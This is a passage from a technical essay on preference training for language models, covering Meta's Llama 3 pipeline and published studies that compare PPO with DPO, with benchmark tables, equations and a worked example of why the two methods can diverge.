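| Long context | – | – | – | 0.1% |

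Most of the human labels were therefore for ordinary conversation, including factual questions and precise instructions, while code and reasoning made up a larger share of the SFT data. The team reports these percentages but not the total number of comparisons. In his newsletter, Interconnects, Lambert used the Llama 2 figures and rumours to estimate that Meta had spent $10–20 million or more on preference data.

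Next, the team trained a reward model, starting from the pretrained language model and using the preference data from every round so far. It kept only pairs labeled "better" or "significantly better", probably because the Llama 2 reward model had agreed poorly with annotators on near-equal pairs. The team reused the Llama 2 loss but dropped its margin term, which had required a wider score gap for clearer preferences and helped less as the data grew.

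The team then used rejection sampling. For each prompt from the annotation work, the best chat model available, usually from the previous round, generated between 10 and 30 responses, and the reward model selected one. Some of the responses came from specialist models, such as a "code expert" for coding prompts, which the team made by continuing pretraining on a trillion tokens of mostly code. The first round had no earlier Llama 3 chat model, so, according to Scialom, the team generated responses with Llama 2.

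The selected responses went into the SFT data, along with synthetic examples for particular skills and a small amount of human-curated material. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes SFT as starting from the pretrained model in each round. Each round inherited mainly data from the one before, in the form of new labels and responses sampled from a better model. For the largest models, SFT ran for 8,500 to 9,000 steps.

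The team then used DPO to train the SFT model on the newest preference pairs. At the reward-model, SFT and DPO stages, they also averaged the weights of models from runs with different data or settings, so the finished model may not match any single DPO run. The team reports no measurements of how averaging affected the text models. For an experimental version that could read images, averaged SFT models consistently did better than the best single model found by searching over settings.

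As the models improved, the team asked annotators for harder prompts in the areas where performance still lagged. Interconnects points out that working in rounds was also practical, because annotation companies deliver their data in batches and small training runs along the way show whether a project is on track.

### The settings of the DPO step

The team set $\beta$ to 0.1 and the learning rate to $10^{-5}$, the same rate it used for SFT. This is odd given Lambert's remark that DPO turned out to need surprisingly low learning rates. But the rate alone doesn't determine how much a run changes the model, and the team mentions only that DPO took fewer steps than SFT. It suspects that the smaller number of steps is why DPO on short texts alone didn't harm the model's handling of long documents, provided that the SFT model was already good at them.

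DPO used mainly the latest batches of preferences, while the reward model trained on all of them. If every round had produced the same number of usable pairs, DPO in the sixth round would have trained on about a sixth of the labels used for the reward model. The team favored recent pairs because they resemble the current model's output. These pairs still came from models of earlier rounds, not from the SFT checkpoint that DPO was about to train, so each DPO run was strictly offline. The pairs probably resembled the smaller models' output less, since Scialom says that annotators worked with the largest model and that the smaller ones learned from the same annotations.

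For the safety data, the team added adversarial prompts, which try to elicit harmful answers, and borderline prompts, which only look harmful, such as a request for ways to steal the spotlight from a friend. The team again favored clear contrasts, and pairs worked particularly well when the two responses were nearly orthogonal in an embedding space, meaning that a network's numerical summaries of them had little in common. The best mix of adversarial, borderline and ordinary prompts varied with model size.

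*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also describes two changes to the DPO loss. The first concerns formatting tokens. Llama 3's chat format marks each message with special tokens: a header gives its source and destination, and a termination token marks its end. Both responses in a pair contain them, and plain DPO counts them like any other token. One update therefore tries to make the termination token more likely after the chosen response and less likely after the rejected one. The team saw models repeat the tail of a response or break off abruptly, and suspected this conflict. It removed the formatting tokens from the log-ratio:

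$$h_\theta(y) = \sum_t m_t \Big[\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $m_t$ is 0 for a formatting token and 1 for every other token. The formatting tokens remain in the model's context, but the preference loss no longer directly changes their probability.

The formula also suggests that the termination token, rather than the header, causes the trouble. A header that opens both responses follows the same prompt in each, so its two log-ratios are equal and cancel when DPO subtracts one from the other. The termination token follows different text in each response, so its log-ratios don't cancel. If the push to make that token less likely generalises to other responses, the model will tend to keep writing after its answer is complete, and if the push to make it more likely generalises, the model will tend to stop early. Together, these effects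 would account for both faults. However, the team presents the conflict as a hypothesis and doesn't compare results with and without the mask.

The second change added a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term to the loss, with a coefficient of 0.2, to train the model to give the chosen response a high probability. The team credits this term with stabilising training and keeping the format intact.

For the image version, the team also changed how DPO handled the reference model. They found that the model learned more if they periodically updated the reference model with a running average of the policy's weights instead of always keeping it frozen. After DPO, they finetuned the model once more on a very small set of conversations that people or the best models had rewritten and checked, so DPO was not the last step for this version. Human evaluators preferred the DPO model to its SFT starting point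 in every round. This is good evidence that DPO improved the model beyond SFT, but it doesn't show how DPO compares with PPO.

### The reward model after PPO

DPO's main appeal is that it needs no separate reward model, but the Llama 3 team used one in every round. For text, the DPO loss used human preference labels, not the reward model's scores. The scores affected the policy one step earlier, when the team used them to choose responses for SFT. The team also used them to prune the SFT data, counting the top quarter of examples by score as high quality. It had Llama models grade the examples too. The two methods often disagreed, and the team kept any example that either rated as high quality.

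Selecting one response from 10 to 30 is a fairly strong filter. On average, the best of 10 samples lies at the 91st percentile of the model's own responses, as ranked by the reward model, and the best of 30 at the 97th. There is also a ceiling on how far the filter can shift the distribution. Choosing the best of $K$ samples gives a KL divergence from the sampling model of at most

$$\log K - \frac{K-1}{K}$$

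which is 1.4 for 10 samples and 2.4 for 30. A reward model with a taste for some strange kind of text can promote it only if the sampling model already produces it once in a few dozen attempts. PPO has no built-in limit of this sort and relies on its KL penalty, though repeated rounds of rejection sampling can also add up to a large shift.

Ross Taylor, a former head of Meta's reasoning team, told Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents* that SFT with rejection sampling is close to PPO anyway. He also gave an example of how much it can help to select well among a model's attempts. Galactica, an earlier Meta model for science, solved about 48% of GSM8K's mathematics problems at the first attempt, but for 98% of them at least one of 100 attempts was correct. A reward model won't find the correct attempt every time, so 98% is an upper limit.

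SFT on selected responses only partly resembles PPO. Both raise the probability of good answers, but only PPO also directly lowers the probability of bad ones. In Llama 3, DPO did this, using pairs that people had labelled. For the image version, the team also built new pairs whose rejected responses were samples that rejection sampling had not selected, so some of the DPO data came from automatic selection.

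The Llama 3 team didn't rely on the reward model for every task. It skipped rejection sampling for tool use because it saw no gain on its benchmarks. For mathematics, it kept only the model's solutions with correct final answers and used additional reward models to remove those with faulty steps. In early experiments with synthetic coding data, training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own output didn't help and could make it worse. The team then ran the generated programs against tests and fed the errors back to the model, keeping only dialogues that passed every check.

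The change from Llama 2 was therefore smaller than the switch to DPO suggests. Llama 3 replaced the PPO step that Touvron and colleagues had used but kept the reward model. It also kept much of the computation spent on generating text, since it generated 10 to 30 responses per prompt. But the team could do this separately from training, with software built for fast generation. A memory-management technique called PagedAttention more than doubled the throughput.

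### Meta's sentence on PPO

Meta's published comparison of the two methods is one sentence in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The team had explored on-policy algorithms such as PPO, and found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following benchmarks like IFEval. In the paper's introduction, they also explain that they avoided reinforcement learning because such algorithms tend to be less stable and harder to scale.

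The claim about compute is plausible. Scaling up the earlier memory count for 8-billion-parameter networks, PPO with four networks of 405 billion parameters would need about 14.6 terabytes, which is all the memory of about 180 GPUs with 80 GB each, before any intermediate results or text generation. DPO would need half as much. Taylor gave Lambert the same general explanation. Lambert guessed that Meta had also computed the reference model's log-probabilities in advance, which would have let it run DPO on its ordinary training software, but Taylor did not confirm this. In Taylor's view, even tens of thousands of GPUs don't remove the constraint, because a company with more compute trains a bigger model and runs into the same limits again.

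The team gives much less evidence for its claim about performance. It reports no scores or settings for PPO, and doesn't say how large the compared models were or how long it spent tuning each method. It also doesn't claim to have used the same preference data for both, and the pipeline's design makes it doubtful that it did. If the PPO runs used the pipeline's own reward model, PPO learned indirectly from the labels of every round, while DPO learned mainly from those of the latest round. DPO could then have won because of the algorithm, its more recent preference pairs, or too little tuning of PPO.

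IFEval is also a narrow test. It has roughly 540 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. The finished 405-billion-parameter model scored 88.6%, against 85.6% for GPT-4o and 88.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the recipe as a whole was competitive in July 2024. The Llama team's formula for confidence intervals gives a score at that level an uncertainty of about 2.7 points in either direction. The team doesn't say how far DPO led PPO, and a lead of a point or two in a single pair of runs would be weak evidence that DPO is better.

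Lambert's account of his own group's PPO models, in the same interview, gives some independent support for the detail about instruction following. The models ignored requests to be concise and wrote far too much, even though PPO had raised their scores on AlpacaEval, a benchmark judged by a language model. A reward model that overrates long answers would produce this pattern, because PPO would train the models to write longer answers whatever the prompt asked for. If Meta's reward model had a similar bias, a better one might have closed the gap on IFEval.

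People close to the project give different weight to performance and convenience in explaining the use of DPO. A member of the post-training team, quoted by Interconnects, said that the loop of rejection sampling, SFT and DPO had performed best empirically. The team member also valued the loop because it was reproducible and let colleagues work separately on code or mathematics and feed their data into one simple process. Taylor warned against reading much into such choices at any large company. In his experience, the reasons are usually practical, and sometimes involve office politics or the favourite method of whoever is in charge.

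Meta's finding carries more weight than a casual trial would, because Meta had used PPO in models it released only three months earlier and evidently had a working implementation. It is reasonable evidence that PPO was not worth the extra compute as a final step for a team training at this scale in 2024, with a strong reward model already selecting the SFT data. It is very weak evidence about which method would do better if both learned from the same pairs. Meta returned to online reinforcement learning for Llama 4 a year later.

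## Evidence that PPO does better on the same preference data

Two 2024 studies, one by Ivison and colleagues and one by Xu and colleagues, made the comparison that Meta did not publish. Both trained models with PPO and DPO on the same preference pairs and found that PPO did better. The models were from the Llama 2 generation or, in one case, the generation before it, and were far weaker than those of 2026. The two studies are still the best direct evidence for PPO because few later comparisons include it.

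### Five datasets and one starting model

The study by Ivison and colleagues comes closest to a strict test. In its main comparison, the policies and reward models all began as copies of the SFT version of Tülu 2 13B, an open model finetuned from Llama 2, so neither method could benefit from a larger model.

To choose the data, the researchers ran DPO on 14 public preference datasets and kept the best one from each kind of source: StackExchange, built from votes on web answers; HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset of human judgements that Rafailov and colleagues had used for dialogue; and UltraFeedback, made up of machine-generated responses and ratings. They added Nectar, another synthetic dataset and the second-best overall, and the 2023 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare chatbots. If choosing datasets by their DPO scores had any effect, it should have favoured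 DPO. Because computing resources were limited, the team cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs, the size of UltraFeedback, while Chatbot Arena had only 20,465.

The team tested every model on 11 benchmarks in six categories and averaged the category scores. The table gives PPO's score minus DPO's in each category, then the two averages.

| Dataset | Factuality | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | DPO average | PPO average |
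|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | −0.2 | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.7 | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | −0.2 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | −1.1 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | −0.4 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | +0.7 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.6 | 61.0 | 62.2 |
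| Mean | −0.1 | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.1 | 57.7 | 58.4 |

PPO had a higher average score than DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points overall. If the methods were equally good, PPO would lead on all five about once in 32 tries. Ivison and colleagues call the average improvement significant, and a paired t-test on the five differences gives a p-value of about 0.04. But the comparison lists a single score for each method and dataset, with no spread across random seeds, and all ten models share one starting point. The evidence that PPO does better is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much better it does. PPO still leads on every dataset in the paper's October 2024 revision, which came four months after the first version.

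A 2026 survey cites this study as showing that DPO can match PPO. That is a fair reading for HH-RLHF and Nectar, where the averages differ by 0.1 and 0.3 points, but a poor one for UltraFeedback, the best of the five datasets. Training on UltraFeedback raised the SFT model's score of 56.8 by 4.2 points with DPO and 5.4 with PPO. A developer would notice the difference, though it is small relative to the total score.

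### Which skills account for the lead

Coding is the only category in which PPO led on every dataset. The SFT model scored 45.1 on coding, while the DPO models averaged 43.5 and the PPO models 46.4. More than half of PPO's average lead therefore comes from DPO lowering the SFT model's score. Nectar is the extreme case, with a coding score of 39.0 after DPO and 45.6 after PPO.

PPO's lead in reasoning depends heavily on one dataset, Nectar, without which it shrinks from 1.3 points to 0.3. Still, Ivison and colleagues noticed a possible reason for the lead. The PPO models were far more likely to work through a mathematics problem step by step, even when the prompt contained no step-by-step examples.

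PPO's entire lead on safety comes from Chatbot Arena. On the other four datasets, DPO was ahead by 0.2 points on average. Training on Chatbot Arena votes lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. The researchers suggest that the volunteers who voted there tended to prefer more toxic responses. PPO may have learned these preferences less thoroughly, which helps when the labels are bad but is hardly evidence that it learns better from preferences. The instruction-following results on the same dataset fit this explanation, since PPO gained 5.5 points over the SFT model and DPO gained 6.6.

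DPO scored higher than PPO on TruthfulQA for four of the five datasets. This benchmark tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. On the fifth dataset, UltraFeedback, PPO was 2.2 points ahead.

PPO and DPO nearly tied on instruction following because PPO did better on AlpacaEval but apparently worse on IFEval. The category averages IFEval and two versions of AlpacaEval, which is judged by a model. PPO led by an average of 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and tended to do better on AlpacaEval 1. Since PPO's category average was only 0.1 points higher than DPO's, it must have trailed by about 3 points or more on IFEval. This agrees with Meta's remark that DPO did especially well on IFEval, and with Lambert's memory of PPO models that scored well on AlpacaEval while ignoring requests to be concise. Lambert is a co-author of this study, so his account may not be independent of it.

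### Data quality matters more than the algorithm

Changing the dataset affected the scores much more than changing the algorithm did. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across the 14 datasets. Among the five datasets that Ivison and colleagues used for both methods, the best beat the worst by 6.3 points with either method, about nine times PPO's average lead over DPO. The best data raised instruction following and truthfulness by more than 8 points over the SFT model. Factuality barely changed with any dataset, which suggests that preference training teaches style and behaviour more readily than facts.

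The five datasets also ranked in the same order under both methods. Five is a small number, but this supports using DPO to find the best data before deciding whether PPO is worth the extra compute.

DPO averaged 58.0 on HelpSteer's 9,270 pairs and 58.1 on the 158,530 pairs of the full HH-RLHF, so more pairs did not make up for worse labels. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback both contain separate ratings for aspects of a response, such as its helpfulness. UltraFeedback also contains an overall rating, so the researchers could build two versions of it. Pairs based on the overall rating gave an average of 60.3, while pairs based on the mean of the separate ratings gave 61.0. Using the existing ratings better therefore added 0.7 points, as much as PPO's average lead over DPO.

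DPO could make up for PPO's advantage when it had more preference data. DPO trained on the full StackExchange, HH-RLHF and Nectar datasets scored 57.8, 58.1 and 59.2, while PPO trained on the reduced versions scored 57.3, 57.9 and 58.7. The DPO runs had between 2.6 and 8 times as many pairs, so these results don't compare the algorithms on equal terms. They are still relevant to a developer who can run DPO on all the data or PPO on only part of it.

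Studies differ on what makes a preference pair good. Ivison and colleagues concluded that picking the right chosen and rejected responses matters more than the quality of the models that wrote them. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that the quality of the chosen response matters most, and that of the rejected response matters less. According to the paper, widening the contrast within a pair helps largely because it tends to bring in a better chosen response. The two findings may be compatible, because carefully rating a fixed pool of responses also puts better ones in the chosen position.

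More recent work compares preference datasets on newer models, but only with DPO. *When Data is the Algorithm* compares five datasets, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, Lambert observed that a popular training library already had seven loss functions for DPO alone, although results usually vary less between such variants than between popular datasets. Switching from DPO to PPO is a larger change, but it also seems to affect results less than switching datasets.

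### Dialogue on Llama 2

Xu and colleagues wanted to know why the most successful chatbots were trained with PPO while DPO led on academic benchmarks. They argued theoretically that DPO can favour responses the preference data never covered, and they ran experiments on dialogue, safety and code.

"Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?" compares the two methods on dialogue, using Llama 2 7B trained on HH-RLHF. A public OpenAssistant reward model that was not used in training scored the results. The SFT model scored 0.532, DPO 0.611 and PPO 0.718. Iterated DPO, with labels from a learned reward model, scored 0.678, which closes about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO.

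Direct comparisons of the responses also favoured PPO, though less clearly. GPT-4 judged pairs of responses to 100 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. Four people also judged each pair.

| Comparison | Judge | PPO wins | Ties | PPO loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO against DPO | GPT-4 | 42 | 28 | 30 |
| PPO against DPO | People | 45 | 26 | 29 |
| PPO against iterated DPO | GPT-4 | 36 | 36 | 28 |
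| PPO against iterated DPO | People | 38 | 29 | 33 |

If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 42 to 30 on 100 prompts would occur about one time in five. Human judges favored the same method by a slightly larger margin, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although GPT-4 agreed with them only about 60% of the time. GPT-4 preferred PPO's response to the dataset's chosen response in 57 cases, and DPO's in 55. PPO's clear lead in reward model score therefore corresponds to only a modest difference in judged quality.

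PPO also did better than DPO when both were trained on only the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF. PPO scored 0.602, while DPO scored 0.544, barely above the SFT model. But PPO trained on this subset scored lower than DPO trained on the full dataset, so the data again mattered about as much as the algorithm.

### The safety result and its starting point

The widest gap between PPO and DPO on fixed preference data comes from SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 expert comparisons. Each entry records which response is more helpful, which is safer, and whether each is safe. Xu and colleagues merged these labels into one preference, choosing the more helpful response if both were safe and the safer one otherwise.

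The paper reports the share of safe responses and a helpfulness score, both measured with evaluation models that the dataset's creators released. Helpfulness is relative to Beaver, a model from the same creators, so a negative score means less helpful than Beaver.

| Training setup on Llama 2 7B | PPO: safe | PPO: helpfulness | DPO: safe | DPO: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, general SFT model | 99.5% | 1.69 | 55.4% | −4.19 |
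| All pairs, extra SFT on safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Pairs with two unsafe responses removed | 92.6% | 5.88 | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Pairs with two safe responses removed as well | 94.9% | −8.04 | 95.8% | −2.86 |

In the first row, PPO's 99.5% safety rate and DPO's 55.4% come from the same preference pairs and the same starting model. But DPO started without the finetuning on chosen responses that Rafailov and colleagues recommend. The starting model was finetuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset whose responses differ from those in SafeRLHF. When Xu and colleagues also finetuned it on SafeRLHF's safe responses, DPO's safety rate rose by 16.4 points. The extra step barely changed PPO's safety rate but made PPO more helpful. The second row, which includes this step, is the fairer comparison, and PPO still leads by about 28 points.

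Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised DPO's safety rate further, to 80.8%, and made the model more helpful. In such pairs even the chosen response is a bad example, and DPO trains the model to prefer it. Also removing pairs in which both responses were safe raised the rate to 95.8%, but the model missed most of what it could have learned from them about helpfulness.

The main comparison sets this 95.8% against PPO's 99.5%, so it does not hold the pairs fixed. The last row of the table does, and DPO does better there on both measures. Only safety was left in the labels, so PPO's reward model scored only safety, and the policy learned to refuse many questions. PPO optimized this narrow reward further than DPO did, which made the model worse. DPO had some advantage, because the filtered PPO runs appear to start from the general SFT model and the DPO runs from the one trained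 on safe responses. Even so, the result is an important exception to the claim that PPO always wins.

Iterated DPO solved the safety problem without that extreme loss of helpfulness. Its safety rate was 86.7% after one round, 99.7% after two, and 99.9% after three and four. Helpfulness stayed near −3, well below PPO's. Results were similar on the first-generation Llama 7B, where iterated DPO reached 100.0% safety with helpfulness of −2.79, while PPO reached 98.6% with +0.66.

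The evaluation models may be biased towards PPO. They presumably learned from judgements much like those in SafeRLHF, the dataset used to train PPO's reward model. If both learned the same mistaken preferences, this could inflate PPO's helpfulness scores, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 28 points in safety.

### The PPO settings that mattered

Poor implementations might explain PPO's poor results in earlier work, so Xu and colleagues added three techniques to PPO one at a time. They tested the techniques on HH-RLHF and on APPS, a set of programming problems at three levels of difficulty.

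The first technique, advantage normalisation, rescales the advantage estimates within each batch:

$$\hat{A}_t = \frac{A_t - \mathrm{mean}(A)}{\mathrm{std}(A)}$$

Normalizing the advantages makes the size of an update independent of the scale of the reward. On APPS, a program earned 10 points if it passed every test and 0 otherwise, so raw advantages could be large and erratic.

Next, they enlarged the batch from 64 responses in their baseline to 512 in their standard setup. A larger batch averages out more noise, which is particularly useful when success is rare. The SFT model solved only 3.9% of the hardest APPS problems in five attempts, so a batch with one attempt at each of 64 such problems would contain at most two or three successes on average, leaving the policy very little to learn from.

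The third technique lets the reference model follow the policy slowly, as an exponential moving average of its weights:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\, \theta_{\text{ref}} + (1-\alpha)\, \theta$$

With $\alpha$ just below 1, the reference follows the policy with a lag, so the KL penalty no longer keeps the policy close to its starting point. The Llama 3 team found a similar update useful for DPO in the image version of the model. But the update changes the objective, so PPO with a moving reference and DPO with a fixed one no longer solve quite the same problem, and PPO may drift further from the SFT model.

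| Version | HH-RLHF reward | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Baseline PPO, batch of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| With advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| With a large batch as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| With a moving reference as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

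On code, whether PPO worked depended on its settings. Baseline PPO cut the SFT model's score on introductory problems by more than half, while PPO with all three techniques raised it by almost 6 points. On dialogue, the techniques added only 0.012 to the score of baseline PPO, which already beat both DPO and iterated DPO.

This limits how much the techniques can explain about earlier results in which PPO did worse. A researcher who judged PPO by the baseline code results would have been wrong to dismiss it, but the earlier results mostly came from dialogue, summaries and sentiment, which are closer to HH-RLHF than to programming contests. Rafailov and colleagues also used normalised rewards and large batches when they tested PPO on film reviews, and it still did worse than DPO.

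The weight of the KL penalty mattered more on dialogue. PPO scored 0.720 at $\beta = 0.05$ and 0.718 at 0.1, but only 0.629 at 0.2. DPO stayed between 0.597 and 0.611 over the same range. A researcher with little time for tuning might therefore have settled on 0.2 and found the two methods nearly equal.

### Code, where PPO had more than preferences

The paper's most dramatic results, on the difficult competitive programming problems in CodeContests, don't belong in a comparison on fixed preference data. The model writes 1,000 programs for each problem, and up to 10 that pass the public tests are then run on hidden tests. Starting from Code Llama 34B, Xu and colleagues reached 22.4% with PPO and 0.0% with DPO. The SFT model scored 15.2%, and AlphaCode, an earlier specialised system with 41 billion parameters, scored 16.4%.

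PPO's reward came from running each new program against test cases. These results were almost always correct, so PPO gained new information throughout training. DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs already in the dataset. The experiment therefore compares DPO on recorded solutions with reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward, meaning a score from an objective check such as a unit test.

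DPO's score of zero was far below that of the SFT model it started from, as well as below PPO's. The DPO-trained model produced meaningless fragments of code, so training had destroyed an ability that the SFT model had. Learning from a fixed set of solutions may have limited what DPO could learn, but that alone doesn't explain why training made the model so much worse.

Iterated DPO also used test results, and it too fell below the SFT model, to 3.2% on CodeContests. The paper describes the procedure in more detail for APPS, where the starting model wrote five programs per problem and the tests sorted them into correct and incorrect. If none was correct, the dataset's own solution became the chosen response, so for hard problems many chosen responses still came from outside the model.

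| Code Llama size | SFT | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13 billion | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34 billion | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

These are scores on introductory APPS problems with five attempts. PPO didn't help at 7 billion parameters, but it helped increasingly at larger sizes, perhaps because a stronger model generates more correct programs to reinforce. DPO again depended heavily on the starting point. Across all difficulty levels, a 13-billion-parameter model trained with DPO solved 0.24% of problems when it started from the pretrained model and 12.8% when it started from the SFT model. With PPO, it solved 13.8% from the pretrained model and 15.1% from the SFT model.

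### Tuning, computation and judges

A sceptic might object that both teams worked harder on PPO than on DPO, and there is some basis for this. According to Interconnects, Ivison and colleagues ran their study partly to find out whether researchers outside industry could get PPO to work as well as companies do. They also found that tuning PPO's KL weight was important. Xu and colleagues devoted a section to improving PPO and kept the PPO checkpoint with the best validation scores. For DPO, they varied the batch size and $\beta$ but report only one learning rate, $10^{-6}$.

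Tuning is unlikely to explain the whole difference on dialogue, because baseline PPO already scored 0.095 above DPO and changing DPO's $\beta$ had little effect. A better learning rate might have narrowed the gap. Tuning is a more plausible explanation for the smaller margins that Ivison and colleagues found, since a better setting could easily account for a lead of 0.7 points.

Academic results might instead understate what PPO can do at a company that has spent years on its software. In the same newsletter, Lambert reports that people he knows in the field considered the open-source tools for large-scale preference training largely broken, and he describes his own group's tools as fickle and out of touch with industry practice. DPO needs far less of this software.

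PPO also used more computation than DPO, because it generated responses during training. On HH-RLHF it ran for five epochs, and DPO for two. Both used the same preference data, but a comparison with equal computation would look less favourable to PPO. Iterated DPO, which also combines new samples with a reward model, came within a few votes of PPO among human judges. On dialogue, then, a good part of PPO's advantage may come from training on the model's own responses rather than from the PPO algorithm itself.

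Extra computation can also go toward a better reward model. When Ivison and colleagues fitted a reward model with 70 billion parameters to the same UltraFeedback pairs, PPO's average rose from 62.2 to 62.8, and its accuracy on GSM8K's mathematics problems rose from 53% to 58%. Using the larger model to pick the best of several SFT responses brought a gain of 10.3 points, against 5.8 with the smaller one. Little of that improvement carried over to the policy trained with PPO. Either PPO's settings left a lot of room for improvement, or it is easier to use a reward model to choose among responses than to train on its scores.

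Some of this evidence is weaker because it relies on model judges. Most of the dialogue results come from a reward model and GPT-4, both of which may give higher scores to longer or more confident answers. The human votes collected by Xu and colleagues partly address this concern. Ivison and colleagues scored coding and school mathematics using test cases and known answers, so judge bias can't explain PPO's lead in those areas, though it could explain its lead on AlpacaEval.

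### Attempts since 2024

Nobody seems to have repeated either study on newer models with PPO itself and found the same lead. The closest attempt is the first Tülu 3 comparison, where PPO did no better than plain DPO on a Llama 3.1 model, using the PPO settings of Ivison and colleagues. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because the starting model, the benchmarks and parts of the setup had changed, but it suggests that a lead of about a point may not hold on a different model.

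A more reliable test would train each method with several random seeds, as Li did for DPO. Within a study of about 240 runs, he trained 20 variants of DPO at 1.5 billion parameters with five seeds each, to avoid mistaking differences between seeds for differences between methods. PPO has had no comparable test. If the average benchmark score varied by half a point from one seed to the next, a researcher would need about eight runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.7 points on one dataset. One PPO run took 56 node-hours in the later Tülu 3 comparison, so eight would take about 450 node-hours, while eight DPO runs would take about 32.

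## Why methods with the same objective produce different models

PPO's lead over DPO on the same pairs is puzzling, because neither the reward model nor the responses that PPO samples add new preference judgements. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) relates this to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Processing data can lose information about its source but can't add any, so it seems that training a reward model first could only make the final model worse.

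However, the inequality only limits what an ideal learner could extract from the preference pairs. DPO may extract less than that, and the pairs may not contain enough information to determine a single policy. Researchers have investigated both as possible causes of PPO's lead.

### When the two optima coincide

Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO has the same optima as reward modelling followed by reinforcement learning, under three conditions. The reward model and the policy must be able to express the same set of rewards, where a policy's reward for a response is $\beta$ times the response's log-ratio. Each stage of training must reach its exact optimum. The network must also be able to represent the objective's optimal policy. A policy and its log-ratio reward are then two ways of writing the same function, so fitting either one to the preference pairs gives the same result.

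The result holds for any number of pairs, even if they include few of the possible responses. But if there are several optima, it doesn't determine which one a training run will reach. Zeng and colleagues point out that the reward that maximises the likelihood of a set of preferences is generally not unique. A constant can be added to every reward for a prompt without changing the policy. A response that appears in no pair can also have any reward, and that reward does affect the policy.

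Real training also doesn't meet the conditions under which the two methods would produce the same model. A standard reward model gives the finished response a single score, whereas DPO's reward is a sum over tokens, so the two may generalise differently from the same preference pairs. PPO also doesn't reach the exact optimum of its objective.

### Three responses and one pair

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The preference data consist of one pair, in which $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$, and $\beta$ is 0.25. The table compares four policies. Its last column gives the value of the shared objective, reward minus KL penalty, if the true rewards are 1, 0 and 0.

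| Policy | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | DPO loss | KL divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Policy A | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.292 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Policy B | 0.19 | 0.002 | 0.808 | 0.292 | 1.49 | −0.18 |
| Exact optimum | 0.982 | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.313 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

Policies A and B have the same DPO loss because both make $y_1$ 95 times as likely as $y_2$, and the loss depends only on that ratio. Policy A is close to the best possible, but policy B gives 81% of its probability to a response that nobody has judged and scores worse than the untrained model on the shared objective.

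PPO can have the same problem. Suppose the reward model scores $y_1$ and $y_2$ correctly but wrongly gives $y_3$ a score of 2. The model fits the pair exactly as well as before, but the optimal policy becomes (0.084, 0.001, 0.915). Policy B is also the exact PPO optimum for a reward model that scores $y_3$ 0.76 higher than $y_1$, and $y_1$ 1.08 higher than $y_2$. The pair rules out neither that reward model nor policy B.

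The methods differ in how they treat $y_3$ when it is absent from the preference data. In PPO, the reward model has to score $y_3$ based on whatever it has learned from other text, and the KL penalty then penalizes favouring a response that is unlikely under the reference model. In DPO, the probability of $y_3$ changes only as a by-product of the changes to $y_1$ and $y_2$.

That by-product may be harmless. If the policy is a table with one adjustable logit per response, gradient descent on the DPO loss raises the logit of $y_1$, lowers that of $y_2$ by the same amount and leaves the third unchanged. When the loss reaches 0.292, the policy is (0.968, 0.010, 0.022), which is better than policy A. But in a language model all responses share the same weights, so an update meant for $y_1$ and $y_2$ also changes $y_3$, and the DPO loss does not control the direction of that change.

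### Xu and colleagues' theorem and its missing response

Before running the experiments that favoured PPO, Xu and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect this result. Their Theorem 4.1 states that every policy PPO can find also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss are ones PPO can't find.

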